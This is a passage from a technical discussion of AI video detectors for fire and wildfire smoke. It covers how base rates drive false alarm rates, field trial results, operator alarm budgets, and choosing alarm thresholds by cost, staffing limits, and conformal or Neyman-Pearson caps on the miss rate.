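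The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* endorses, with clarifications, industry guidance on using IEC 61508 certificates to support the acceptance of commercial equipment for nuclear safety uses. A certificate for a camera's processor could therefore help to show that the hardware is dependable, but it would provide no evidence about how many fires the model misses.

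A more recent technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), deals with AI directly, though it offers guidance rather than binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that can meet existing safety standards, technology that can't but for which other methods can compensate, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A fire detector with a fixed model, a narrow task and a person as backup probably belongs in the second of these classes, and the other methods would largely be the tests described above.

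ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for a safety argument specific to the AI component, with evidence about the training and test data as well as the finished model, and for monitoring after release. It doesn't apply to fire cameras, but a plant could borrow its structure, since both safety cases depend on whether the data cover the scenes the system will encounter.

Video fire detectors also have their own product standards, including ISO 7240-29 and FM Approvals' standard 3232. Approval tests expose a product to specified fires under specified conditions. They work well for rejecting bad products and comparing products on equal terms, but they can't establish a low miss rate. If a detector detected all twelve fires in a test of twelve different fires, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would still be 22 percent, and only for fires like those in the test.

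## Why rare fires make most raw alarms false

Test fires show how often a detector misses a fire, but the share of its alarms that are false depends heavily on how rare fires are. A detector that wrongly flags only one smoke-free frame in 43 can still raise more than a hundred false alarms for every real one, because nearly all the frames it examines are smoke-free.

### One day on a network of 1,000 cameras

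Suppose a network has 1,000 cameras that each take one frame a minute, and 300 of the day's frames show smoke. Its detector has a false alarm rate of 2.3 percent and a miss rate of 4.8 percent per image, the rates Sandireddy measured for a compact detector on the D-Fire test images.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with smoke | 286 | 14 | 300 |
| Frames without smoke | 33,113 | 1,406,587 | 1,439,700 |
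| Total | 33,399 | 1,406,601 | 1,440,000 |

Precision is 286 / 33,399, or 0.86 percent, so about one alarm in 117 is real.

Bayes' rule gives the same result without a table. The chance that a frame shows smoke and also raises an alarm equals P(alarm | smoke) × P(smoke). It also equals P(smoke | alarm) × P(alarm). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(alarm) gives

P(smoke | alarm) = P(alarm | smoke) × P(smoke) / P(alarm)

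Here P(smoke) is the base rate, 300 / 1,440,000, or about 0.00021. P(alarm) covers real and false alarms together:

P(alarm) = 0.952 × 0.00021 + 0.023 × 0.99979 ≈ 0.0232

The rule then gives 0.952 × 0.00021 / 0.0232, or about 0.0086.

Odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, make it easier to see why the result is so low. An alarm multiplies the odds of smoke by 0.952 / 0.023, or about 41. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 4,799, so they rise only to about 1 to 116. In D-Fire, 54 percent of the images show fire or smoke, so the same two rates would give a precision of 98 percent.

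Eliminating misses would raise precision only from 0.86 to 0.90 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02 percent, or one smoke-free frame in 5,000.

The figure of 300 smoke frames is a guess based on incident numbers. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*, ALERTCalifornia supported the response to about 3,600 wildfire incidents in 2025 with more than 1,200 cameras. That is about ten fires a day, which would produce 300 frames if each spent half an hour in view of one camera. If three cameras filmed each fire for three hours, there would be 5,400 smoke frames and precision would rise to about 13 percent. The operator would gain little, because most of the extra alarms would be for fires already reported.

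Plants have fewer cameras but also far fewer fires. With the same error rates, twenty cameras would raise about 660 false alarms a day, and almost every day there would be no real fire.

### Benchmark images and ordinary footage

The 2.3 percent could be much too high or too low for a real camera. D-Fire's images without fire or smoke often show scenes that look like fire or smoke. Some developers choose such images on purpose. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023), for example, describes a collection with many added smoke-free images that older detectors had mistaken for smoke. A camera should raise fewer alarms on an ordinary clear afternoon than on images like these. But a benchmark can also be too easy, for example if it leaves out night-time or a month of sea fog.

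In *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning*, Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020) reported false alarms from both a test set and live use. The test set had 150 smoke-free images, deliberately including clouds and fog, and the system raised an alarm on eight of them, or 5.3 percent. In October 2019 they ran it live on 65 cameras in Southern California for nine days. It flagged 1,873 of 184,160 images, and some of the flagged images did show smoke, so its false alarm rate was at most about 1 percent. The live system also adjusted its thresholds to each camera's recent history, but that cut false positives by only 30 percent, too little to explain the difference between the two rates.

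At 1 percent, the example network would still have about 14,400 false alarms a day. Nobody can work out the site's rate from the benchmark, and that matters more than whether the benchmark's rate is too high or too low. The ranking of models can also change between a test set and real use. *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models* (2026) covers maps of expected fire activity rather than cameras, but the model that ranked lowest on its test set had the lowest false alarm rate across the whole region.

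A site can measure its false alarm rate by running the detector on ordinary footage for some weeks and having a person check every alarm. This doesn't require lighting any fires. The footage needs to include different seasons and times of day, since one foggy week can produce more alarms than the rest of the month.

### Correcting a score for the base rate

Recalibration on a test set builds that set's base rate into the scores. If testers know the base rate where the cameras will operate, they can correct for the difference:

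corrected odds = odds of the score × (deployment odds of smoke / test-set odds of smoke)

An image score of 0.9, correctly calibrated on a test set where half the images show smoke, gives odds of 9 to 1 (0.9 / 0.1). The odds of smoke in that test set are 1 to 1, so the score multiplies the odds by 9. On the example network, the odds of smoke are 1 to 4,799, so the corrected odds are 9 to 4,799, a probability of about 0.2 percent.

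The correction works because the odds that a frame shows smoke equal the base-rate odds multiplied by how many times more often smoke frames get this score than smoke-free frames do. The formula replaces the base-rate odds and keeps the multiplier.

This assumes that smoke and smoke-free images each look the same in both settings and that only the mix differs, which is doubtful for fire cameras. If the smoke-free test images were unusually confusing, fewer ordinary frames will score 0.9, and the true chance of smoke will be higher than 0.2 percent. A source of false alarms that the test set lacked, such as the floodlit snow described earlier, lowers that chance.

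The correction subtracts 8.5 from the detector's raw number for every frame. This amounts to changing *b* in Platt scaling, so it doesn't make the detector any better at telling smoke from cloud. A frame would need an original score of 0.9998 to have an even chance of showing smoke. Few test sets could confirm a score that high, because a tester would expect only one error in 4,800 images with that score.

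The base rate also varies. On a hot, windy afternoon when smoke is twenty times as common as usual, the same score of 0.9 would correspond to about a 3.6 percent chance of smoke. A network could use separate base rates for different seasons and hours if it had enough records to estimate them.

### SmokeyNet and FIgLib

The best-known public benchmark for early wildfire smoke has the same imbalance between test set and reality. *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021) describes 24,800 images of 315 fires, taken by fixed cameras on mountaintops in Southern California. A typical sequence runs from 40 minutes before a fire starts to 40 minutes after, with one image a minute. These sequences are much closer to a lookout's task than photographs collected from the web, because the smoke is faint at first and the system has to detect it as it appears.

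SmokeyNet, the network they trained on it, examines two consecutive frames and cuts each into 45 overlapping tiles so that a small plume doesn't vanish when the software shrinks the picture. A convolutional network processes every tile, and an LSTM combines each tile with the same tile one minute earlier. A vision transformer then relates the tiles to one another and produces a score for the whole frame.

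| Network | Precision | Smoke images found | Average minutes to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmokeyNet, two frames | 89.8% | 76.5% | 3.1 |
| SmokeyNet, three frames | 90.9% | 76.1% | 2.9 |
| ResNet50, one frame | 63.4% | 89.9% | 1.0 |

Three lab members each looked at one image from each of the 62 test fires, along with the frame before it. Their precision averaged 93.5 percent, and they found 74.4 percent of the smoke images. SmokeyNet was therefore close to human performance on this task. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, detected fires two minutes sooner than SmokeyNet, but judging by its precision and accuracy, it also raised an alarm on more than half of the smoke-free images.

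About half the FIgLib images show smoke, which Dewangan and colleagues warn is unlike real use. SmokeyNet's results imply a false alarm rate of roughly 9 percent per image. At that rate, the example network would have about 130,000 false alarms a day, and precision would fall from 90 percent to 0.2 percent. The real figures might be better or worse, because the smoke-free images all come from shortly before a fire and the team left out night fires.

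Many of the errors also had causes that persisted from one frame to the next. SmokeyNet repeatedly misclassified low clouds as smoke, and it never detected one fire because the smoke rose directly behind a transmission tower.

### Requiring several frames in a row

The simplest way to cut false alarms is to wait for several positive frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false positives in a row would be 0.023³, and the example network would have about 18 such runs a day. Each positive frame would multiply the odds of smoke by 41, so after three the chance of smoke would be about 94 percent.

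But fog that resembles smoke at 6:00 usually resembles it at 6:01 too. Suppose that after one false positive, the next frame from that camera is also a false positive 90 percent of the time. The table compares the two cases. It also gives the average number of frames until an alarm for a clear plume, which the detector finds in 95.2 percent of frames, and for a faint one, which it finds in half. These averages treat the plume frames as independent.

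| Positive frames required | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, persistent errors | Frames until alarm, clear plume | Frames until alarm, faint plume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,100 | 33,100 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 in a row | 762 | 29,800 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 3 in a row | 18 | 26,800 | 3.3 | 14 |

When errors persist from frame to frame, the second and third positive frames add almost no evidence, since each multiplies the odds of smoke by only 0.952 / 0.9, or about 1.06. Waiting for them still delays the alarm, especially for faint smoke, which is the most important to catch early. A real plume usually grows, so the alarm would probably take less than the full 14 minutes, but a single missed frame restarts the count. Accepting any three of the last five frames would shorten the wait but let through more false alarms.

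The delay also depends on how often the camera points in each direction. All Things FirstNet's *How AI Wildfire Detection Helps First Responders Find Fires Faster* puts a full sweep by an ALERTCalifornia camera at about two minutes. The third sighting of a hillside would then come at least four minutes after the first.

When errors persist, grouping repeated alarms helps more than waiting does. In the example, the 33,100 false positives would form about 3,300 episodes averaging ten frames each. Sending one alert per episode would cut the number of alerts by 90 percent, and also requiring three frames would reduce it to about 2,700. Govil and colleagues sent one notification and then suppressed the rest from that camera until an hour had passed without detectable smoke. However, a second fire could start in the same view during that time without triggering a new notification.

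### Growth, other cameras and known sources

Software can also check whether a suspicious patch keeps rising from one place, as smoke does, or moves along with a vehicle, as dust does. Looking for change alone isn't enough. In *AI4Fire*, a basic detector that compared each frame with an earlier one found 92 percent of the smoke frames but also flagged 43 percent of the clear ones. Even these results overstated the detector's ability, because the time gap between the paired frames differed between smoke and clear pictures. With equal gaps, its accuracy fell to 54 percent, barely better than guessing. The general-purpose AI models in the same test still benefited modestly from an earlier frame after this correction. They found 6 percentage points more of the smoke frames, and their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of smoke and clear frames they got right, rose by 2 points.

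Combining several checks can work better. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, used five levels of filtering and confirmation over several frames, and their false alarm rate for fire and smoke fell from 52 to 4 percent. That is a large improvement, but on a detector that was nearly unusable. The two figures don't show how much of the improvement came from confirmation over several frames. A 4 percent rate would also still be far too high if it applied to every minute of footage.

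A second camera provides more independent evidence than a second frame from the same camera, because dirt on the first lens or glare from its angle doesn't affect the second. According to Microsoft, ALERTCalifornia's system compares camera angles before it sends an alert. Lines of sight from two cameras also cross at the source, which gives the fire's location. Widespread fog can still cause false alarms on both cameras, and many places are visible from only one. PG&E's *EPIC 3.45 Automated Fire Detection from Wildfire Alert Cameras* (2024) describes this second problem in a trial that used 160 of the utility's more than 600 cameras. Where only one camera could see an incident, staff had to estimate the location from a single view. A network should therefore give an alarm higher priority when two cameras agree, but not require a second camera to confirm it.

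Some false alarms come from known places. In Sonoma County, steam from the Geysers geothermal field once triggered the AI, as Scientific American's *AI Could Spot Wildfires Faster Than Humans* recounts. An installer can mask that part of the picture, but then a real fire at the steam field would raise no alarm. Raising the threshold there is safer. Govil and colleagues did this automatically for each square of the picture:

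1. Find the highest score the square received in the past three days, within a two-hour window around the current time of day.
2. Average that score with 1 and use the result as the new threshold. A past maximum of 0.4 gives a threshold of 0.7, and a past maximum of 0 gives the usual 0.5.

This works for fog that returns every morning, but it could also hide a fire that smoulders for days, because yesterday's high scores would raise today's threshold in the same square. In a plant, scheduled welding is the equivalent known source, and masking it is reasonable only while a human fire watch is present.

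### False alarm rates in the field

Few operators publish the figure a buyer most needs, which is the number of false alarms per camera per day. The 2019 trial by Govil and colleagues is an exception. After the researchers adjusted the threshold and suppressed repeats, the system sent 494 notifications in nine days, of which 103 (21 percent) showed smoke from real fires. The other 391 were false, an average of about two-thirds of a notification per camera per day, and clouds caused most of them.

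On 1,000 cameras, that rate would mean about 670 false notifications a day instead of 33,100. The comparison needs some care because the system checked each camera only about every four and a half minutes on average, and the nine days included dangerous fire weather, which probably raised the share of real alarms. The median delay from the first visible smoke to detection was 13.5 minutes. Dewangan and colleagues point out that nobody reported how many fires the system missed.

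Govil and colleagues judged their system at least ten times better than ForestWatch, an older commercial product that gave 10 to 30 false alerts a day in a Canadian trial after tuning. But they compared their rate per camera with the Canadian system's total, without giving its number of cameras. Their own system's total was 43 a day. In an Australian trial, the median detection time was 46 minutes for ForestWatch and 39 for its competitor FireWatch, counted from ignition rather than from the first visible smoke.

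EPRI's *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2021) describes a pilot in which Pano AI's final model detected 60 percent of test fires within four minutes of visible smoke and 85 percent within ten. The false positive rate fell from about 1.6 percent in late July to 0.37 percent in early October, but EPRI doesn't say what this is a percentage of. If it is the share of camera rotations that produced a false alarm, at one rotation a minute, the October rate would still mean about five false alarms per station per day before analysts removed those caused by dust, geyser plumes and industrial smoke.

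PG&E's later trial was less encouraging. Systems from three vendors consistently identified fires, but not consistently faster than the methods its staff already used, and the company chose none of them. PG&E then tested a fourth vendor's system, which came close to its targets. More recent accounts mostly compare the cameras with emergency calls. An Arizona Public Service meteorologist told Pineda and Peterson that the technology notifies the utility an average of about 45 minutes before the first call. That lead is valuable, but a buyer can't tell from the average how many false alarms the analysts had to clear to get it.

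### An alarm budget

An alarm budget is the number of alerts an operator can check properly in a given time. Wildfire networks have no widely accepted figure, so the closest guidance comes from refineries and chemical plants.

EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation and considers one to two manageable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met the recommended rate and another quarter were in the manageable range. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, EEMUA's Publication 191 and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 give a long-term maximum of 12 alarms an hour. An alarm flood is a rate beyond what an operator can manage, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example.

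These limits apply only roughly to fire watch. A refinery operator usually has to adjust the process after an alarm, whereas a fire analyst can dismiss an obvious cloud in seconds but may need several minutes and a second camera to check a doubtful plume. A network can calculate its own limit by timing its analysts. If a check takes three minutes on average and an analyst can spend half of each hour on checks, the limit is ten checks an hour per analyst.

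One operator position staffed around the clock can handle 144 alarms a day at six an hour. The example network's 33,399 raw alarms would need 232 such positions, or 116 at twelve an hour. The 2019 trial's 494 notifications from 65 cameras averaged about 2.3 an hour, well within what one operator can handle, but the same rate per camera across 1,000 cameras would need about six positions at six an hour. The alarm budget also needs a limit for peaks, because a dawn fog can set off a hundred cameras within ten minutes even when the average is low.

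A budget of 144 alarms a day would limit each camera in the example network to about one alarm a week. If there were ten fires a day and each triggered one alarm, the other 134 alarms would still be false, and operators tend to take alarms less seriously when most are false.

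## How the alarm threshold is chosen

A lower alarm threshold detects more fires but raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it is deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional fire detected. At many installations, nobody makes that decision explicitly because the software's default threshold stays in place. The alternatives are to choose a threshold that minimises the expected loss from errors, keeps the number of alarms within what staff can check, or caps the miss rate.

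### Default thresholds and the F1 score

The software for the widely used YOLOv8 detectors has a default threshold of 0.25, and 0.5 is another common choice. If the score is a calibrated probability, a system with a threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm whenever fire is at least as likely as not. That minimizes expected harm only if a missed fire is exactly as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.25 is right if a missed fire is three times as bad. Few fire services would agree with either weighting. If the scores aren't calibrated, the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular weighting.

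Mean average precision can't help operators choose a threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would never raise an alarm. In *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure that does identify a best threshold, and found that this threshold varied significantly between detectors and kinds of object. But their measure penalizes a missed object and a false detection equally. They also searched for the best threshold in steps of 0.01, which is too coarse if the right threshold for a fire alarm is 0.002.

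Some developers instead choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision with the share of fires found:

F1 = 2 × real alarms / (alarms + fires)

Raising an alarm on one more frame, which has a probability *p* of showing fire, adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, 2*p* to the numerator. F1 therefore rises only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. For calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014).

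If the threshold is chosen to maximise F1, a detector with a best F1 of 0.9 gets a threshold of 0.45, which is right if a miss costs 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. A detector with a best F1 of 0.6 gets a threshold of 0.3, which is right if a miss costs 2.3 times as much. The implied cost of a missed fire thus depends on the quality of the detector, which makes no sense. For the road-scene detector that Taylor and colleagues studied, F1 implied a cost ratio of about 1.8. Even F2, which gives more weight to finding objects, implied only 6.2.

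F1 also depends on how common fires are in the test set. Lipton and colleagues point out that if a detector is completely uninformative, raising an alarm on everything maximises F1.

### Minimising the expected cost

A cost rule states the prices openly. Let *C*(false) be the cost of checking a false alarm and *C*(miss) the cost of missing a fire. If the chance of fire is *p*, raising an alarm costs (1 − *p*) × *C*(false) on average, and not raising one costs *p* × *C*(miss). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

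*p* ≥ *C*(false) / (*C*(false) + *C*(miss))

Suppose checking an alarm costs $5 and missing a fire costs $50,000. The threshold is then 5 / 50,005, or about 0.0001, so an alarm is worth raising even if only one in 10,000 such alarms is real. Taylor and colleagues use the same rule with a single setting, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed fire.

A threshold this low can be below the base rate. On the example network of 1,000 cameras, about one frame in 4,800 shows smoke, so a frame picked at random has twice the required probability. The rule would send every frame to a person except those whose scores cut the odds of smoke by more than half. If the detector's scores are calibrated on test images of which half show smoke, the threshold is about 0.32. If the network has 5,400 smoke frames a day instead of 300, the threshold on the same scale falls to 0.026, and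 nobody knows the base rate well enough to choose between the two thresholds.

The rule also works only if scores are accurate at very low probabilities. Among 10,000 independent frames that each have a 0.0001 chance of fire, a tester expects one fire and has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Telling 0.0001 from 0.0002 with reasonable confidence takes about 100,000 frames, which should contain ten fires at the lower probability and twenty at the higher. Checking that many frames at $5 each costs $500,000. Many of them won't have a usable score, because the software discards boxes that score below its minimum and gives a frame without boxes a score of zero.

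Calibration can fail at much higher probabilities than these. Taylor and colleagues fitted a model that converts a detector's outputs into the probability that a box is real. On ordinary road scenes, its average calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But in fog, 17 percent of the boxes with predicted probabilities near a threshold of 9.1 percent were real, so the rule rejected boxes it should have kept.

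The cost of a missed fire is also uncertain. Most missed wildfires burn little and a few destroy towns, so an estimate of the average cost could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the threshold would be wrong by about the same factor. If a fire stays in view for thirty frames, assigning the full $50,000 to each missed frame overstates the cost, because the system may still detect the fire in the next frame. Spreading the cost evenly over the thirty frames gives about $1,670 per frame and raises the threshold thirtyfold, to 0.003.

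The formula fails when operators are overloaded, because it assumes every check costs $5, however many there are. An operator position that can handle 144 alarms a day can check a 145th only by leaving another unchecked, and that one might be a fire. If the unchecked alarm has a 0.86 percent chance of being real, the average on the example network, the expected loss is 0.0086 × $50,000, or $430. Adding this to the $5 raises the threshold from 0.0001 to about 0.0086. A fully occupied operator should therefore check the alarms most likely to be real, regardless of the dollar figures.

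### Fitting the alarms to the staff

If staffing is the real limit, a network can start from its alarm budget and look for the lowest miss rate that fits:

1. Run the detector on several weeks of ordinary footage, including bad weather.
2. Group repeated alarms from the same source, and count the groups at each possible threshold.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the count stays within the budget.
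4. Measure the miss rate at that threshold on labelled fire images.

Lowering the threshold can only reduce the miss rate, so the best threshold is the lowest one that stays within the alarm budget. The first three steps need no fires, which makes this method practical at a new site. A buyer can also use it to compare two detectors fairly, by setting both to raise the same number of alarms and comparing their miss rates.

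Choosing the threshold requires ordinary footage. Without grouping, a budget of 144 alarms on 1.44 million frames allows one alarm per 10,000 frames. The D-Fire test set has only about 2,000 smoke-free images, so a detector with this false alarm rate and one five times better would probably both raise no false alarms on it.

Even when the average number of alarms is within budget, fog can trigger more than operators can review. The software can show the highest-scoring alarms first, but this raises the effective threshold, and alarms for faint smoke are reviewed last.

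The more serious weakness is that the method sets no limit on the miss rate. A network that skips the fourth step could stay within its budget for years while missing most fires.

### A cap on the miss rate

The remaining approach starts from the miss rate. Someone decides that the system may miss at most 5 percent of fire images, say, and then finds the highest threshold that meets this target. Split conformal prediction, a general method for putting guarantees on the output of a trained model, gives a simple way to do it. The user takes *n* fire images that played no part in training, ranks their image scores from lowest to highest, and uses the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, where

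*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

Here α is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 199 images and a target of 5 percent, *k* = 0.05 × 200 = 10. Suppose the ten lowest scores are 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.27. The threshold is the tenth of these, 0.27, and the system raises an alarm on any frame that scores 0.27 or higher.

To see why this works, add one new fire image to the 199. If nothing distinguishes it from the others in advance, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The system misses it only if its score is below the old tenth-lowest score, which means that it takes one of the ten lowest places. The chance of that is 10 / 200, or 5 percent. (Ties can only make it smaller.)

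The argument doesn't require calibrated scores, smoke-free images or a base rate.

This method requires enough images of fires. With fewer than 19, *k* is zero for a 5 percent target, and the only safe policy is to raise an alarm on every frame. A 1 percent target needs at least 99 images, and a 0.1 percent target needs 999. The detector must also be able to meet the target. If it draws no box on ten or more of the 199 images, the tenth-lowest score is zero, and every frame triggers an alarm.

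### Exchangeability

The new image has an equal chance of taking any place because we assume exchangeability, which means that the 199 old images and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. If the old images all show daytime fires and the new fire starts at night, this assumption fails and the 5 percent figure is no longer reliable.

Near-duplicate frames of the same fire also invalidate the guarantee, so the user should give each fire a single score, such as the highest image score in its first five minutes of visible smoke. The guarantee then covers the share of fires that the system fails to detect within five minutes, which is more useful than the share of images. However, this method requires data from 199 separate fires.

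Archives have another bias that is harder to remove. They include only fires that somebody noticed, so they lack those that were too faint or too brief. For this reason alone, the true miss rate is probably higher than the cap.

The people choosing the threshold must also set the target, α, before they look at the held-out data, as Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. A team that tries 1 percent, dislikes the false alarms and switches to 3 percent no longer has the guarantee.

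### An average guarantee and a stronger one

Even when the assumption holds, the 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 199 fires that a user might have collected, and a user has only one of them. If that set contains few difficult fires, the tenth-lowest score will be too high, and the system will miss more than 5 percent of fires for as long as it uses that threshold. The true miss rate is above 5 percent for about 46 percent of sets this size, but nine sets in ten give a rate between about 3 and 8 percent.

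A threshold that keeps the observed error within a limit may not keep the true error within it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this with a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets and, for each one, chose a threshold that kept the observed error at or below 5 percent. The true error was below 5 percent in only about half of the cases, and cross-validation did no better.

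Their remedy uses the same ranking but a lower place in it. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, the true miss rate exceeds α only when fewer than *k* of the *n* images come from the hardest α of all fires. The chance of that is at most

Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from 0 to *k* − 1

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* images from *n*. The user takes the largest *k* that keeps this sum below a chosen limit, such as 5 percent. For 199 images, *k* falls from 10 to 5, which lowers the threshold in the invented list of scores from 0.27 to 0.11.

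| Fire images | Conformal *k* | Chance that true miss rate exceeds 5% | Neyman-Pearson *k* | Chance that true miss rate exceeds 5% | Average miss rate, Neyman-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 43% | 1 | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| 199 | 10 | 46% | 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1,999 | 100 | 49% | 84 | 4.3% | 4.2% |

The price of the stronger guarantee is more false alarms, because the system has to aim well below 5 percent to be fairly sure of staying under it. More data reduces this price. With 1,999 fires the system can aim for 4.2 percent, but with 59 it has to aim for 1.7. The minimum number of fires also rises, from 19 to 59 for a 5 percent cap and from 99 to 299 for a 1 percent cap. These are the same numbers as for a test without any misses, since both calculations ask how likely a sample is to contain none of the hardest fires. (The paper gives two further minimums, 45 and 29, with their conditions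 swapped. A 5 percent cap with 90 percent certainty needs 45 images, and a 10 percent cap with 95 percent certainty needs 29.)

*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method unchanged to a different kind of data. The method doesn't help with a new season or a new camera, because it assumes that the images are independent and come from the same source as future ones. Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation.

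The stronger version is the better choice for a plant, where a single camera may replace a person for years. The weaker version holds only on average over the fires that might have been tested, so it offers little assurance if the plant happened to test an easy set.

### Conformal thresholds on two fire detectors

Sandireddy applied the conformal rule to fire images. The study is a single-author preprint and uses only still images, but it reports the false alarm rate that comes with each limit on missed fires, which most detector papers leave out.

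The two detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, are the pair whose miss rates at a threshold of 0.5 differed so much. Other people had trained them on D-Fire. Sandireddy counted a test image as positive if its labels included any fire or smoke, and compared three rules for turning boxes into an image score:

- The highest score of any box.
- The noisy-OR of the three highest-scoring boxes, which is 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)(1 − *c*₃). It lets several weak boxes add up.
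- The highest score among boxes that cover at least 0.1 percent of the image, on the theory that smaller boxes are mostly noise.

In the ridge-top example, the boxes that remained after duplicate removal scored 0.62, 0.31 and 0.04. The first rule gives an image score of 0.62. Noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.38 × 0.69 × 0.96, or about 0.75. If the distant column covers less than 0.1 percent of the frame, the size rule excludes it, and the image score is at most 0.31, the score for the tractor's dust.

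To test the thresholds, Sandireddy randomly split the images in half 200 times. Each time, he set the threshold on the positive images in one half and measured both error rates on the other. The table shows the miss rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5, then the average false alarm rate with conformal thresholds for three miss-rate targets.

| Detector and rule | Miss rate at 0.5 | False alarms, 10% target | False alarms, 5% target | False alarms, 1% target |
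|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, highest score | 17.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n, noisy-OR | 7.6% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n, no small boxes | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s, highest score | 8.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s, noisy-OR | 4.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s, no small boxes | 9.9% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

The average miss rate was at or just below the target in all 18 combinations of detector, rule and target. With the highest-score rule and a 5 percent target, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore too high for either detector, and the two need different thresholds.

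Meeting the targets was nearly guaranteed, because random halves of one collection are exchangeable. It shows that the procedure was carried out correctly, but not that the thresholds would hold on a new hillside. Sandireddy also noticed two near-duplicates among the missed images. Any such pairs that fell into different halves made the halves more alike than two real sites would be.

The false alarm rates are more informative for users. They stay between 1.2 and 3.0 percent at the 5 percent target but rise to between 6.7 and 21.9 percent at the 1 percent target. Avoiding the last few misses adds many false alarms because those misses include the tiny fires and faint plumes described earlier, some of which got no box at any threshold.

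Ignoring small boxes did the most harm at the strict target, so that rule looks like a bad choice for wildfire cameras. Noisy-OR had the lowest false alarm rate throughout, but with about 1,000 smoke-free images in each half, the difference between 2.3 and 1.9 percent is only about four images. Noisy-OR would also give a high score to several weak boxes along a bank of cloud, so a network should test it on its own footage first.

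The detectors missed images with smoke only more often than average, which matters for early warning because smoke usually appears on a wildfire camera before flames do. With a target miss rate of 5 percent and the highest-score rule, the two detectors found more than 99 percent of the images with both fire and smoke, 95.4 and 98.1 percent of those with fire only, and 91.8 and 91.4 percent of those with smoke only. An operator watching for the first smoke would therefore face a miss rate of more than 8 percent, despite the 5 percent target.

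All of these figures also somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because an alarm on a positive image counts as a detection even if the detector missed the plume and the box that set off the alarm marked a cloud.

Research on predicting fire spread suggests that the right threshold can be far lower than 0.28. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (2026) covers maps of where a fire will spread, not camera detection. In one example, the predicted probability peaks at about 0.8 and falls towards the edges. A threshold of 0.5 misses most of the burning area, while the threshold for a 5 percent cap on missed pixels is 0.002.

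### When the cap and the budget conflict

A cap on missed fires sets the highest acceptable threshold, and a limit on the number of alarms sets the lowest. Any threshold between them satisfies both, but no threshold does if the alarm limit requires a higher one than the cap on misses allows.

On the example network, a 5 percent cap with YOLOv8n and the highest-score rule produces about 33,000 false alarms a day, far above the budget of 144. Grouping repeated alarms might cut that to 3,300, which is still about 23 times the budget. The real numbers may be lower than the estimates from D-Fire, but they would have to be much lower to meet the budget.

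Tightening the cap to 1 percent makes the conflict worse. It would add about 99,000 false alarms a day and catch about 12 more of the day's 300 smoke frames, which is roughly 8,500 false alarms for each extra frame caught. At $5 a check, each of those frames would cost about $42,000. At a cost of $50,000 per missed frame, the cost rule would justify the change, even though the network would need almost 700 more operator positions.

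If no threshold keeps both missed fires and the analysts' workload at acceptable levels, operators can buy a better detector, rely less on the current one by adding a second camera or a human watch, or hire more analysts. They can also accept a higher miss rate, but they should decide this explicitly. If someone raises the threshold just to reduce the number of alarms, the miss rate rises without anyone having agreed to it.

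### Separate thresholds for smoke, sites and weather

The obvious remedy for the shortfall on smoke-only images is to set a threshold from those images. Sandireddy plans to try thresholds for each category but hasn't reported any. A simple video detector that Oksuz and colleagues built offers some support, since it was more accurate with separate thresholds for each kind of object than with a shared one. A fire system could use one threshold for flame boxes and another for smoke boxes and raise an alarm if any box scores above its threshold, though the false alarms from both would add up.

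Andéol and colleagues work with a more flexible version of the conformal rule, called conformal risk control. Instead of counting each image as a hit or a miss, it gives the image a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of its plumes that the detector missed. The user chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

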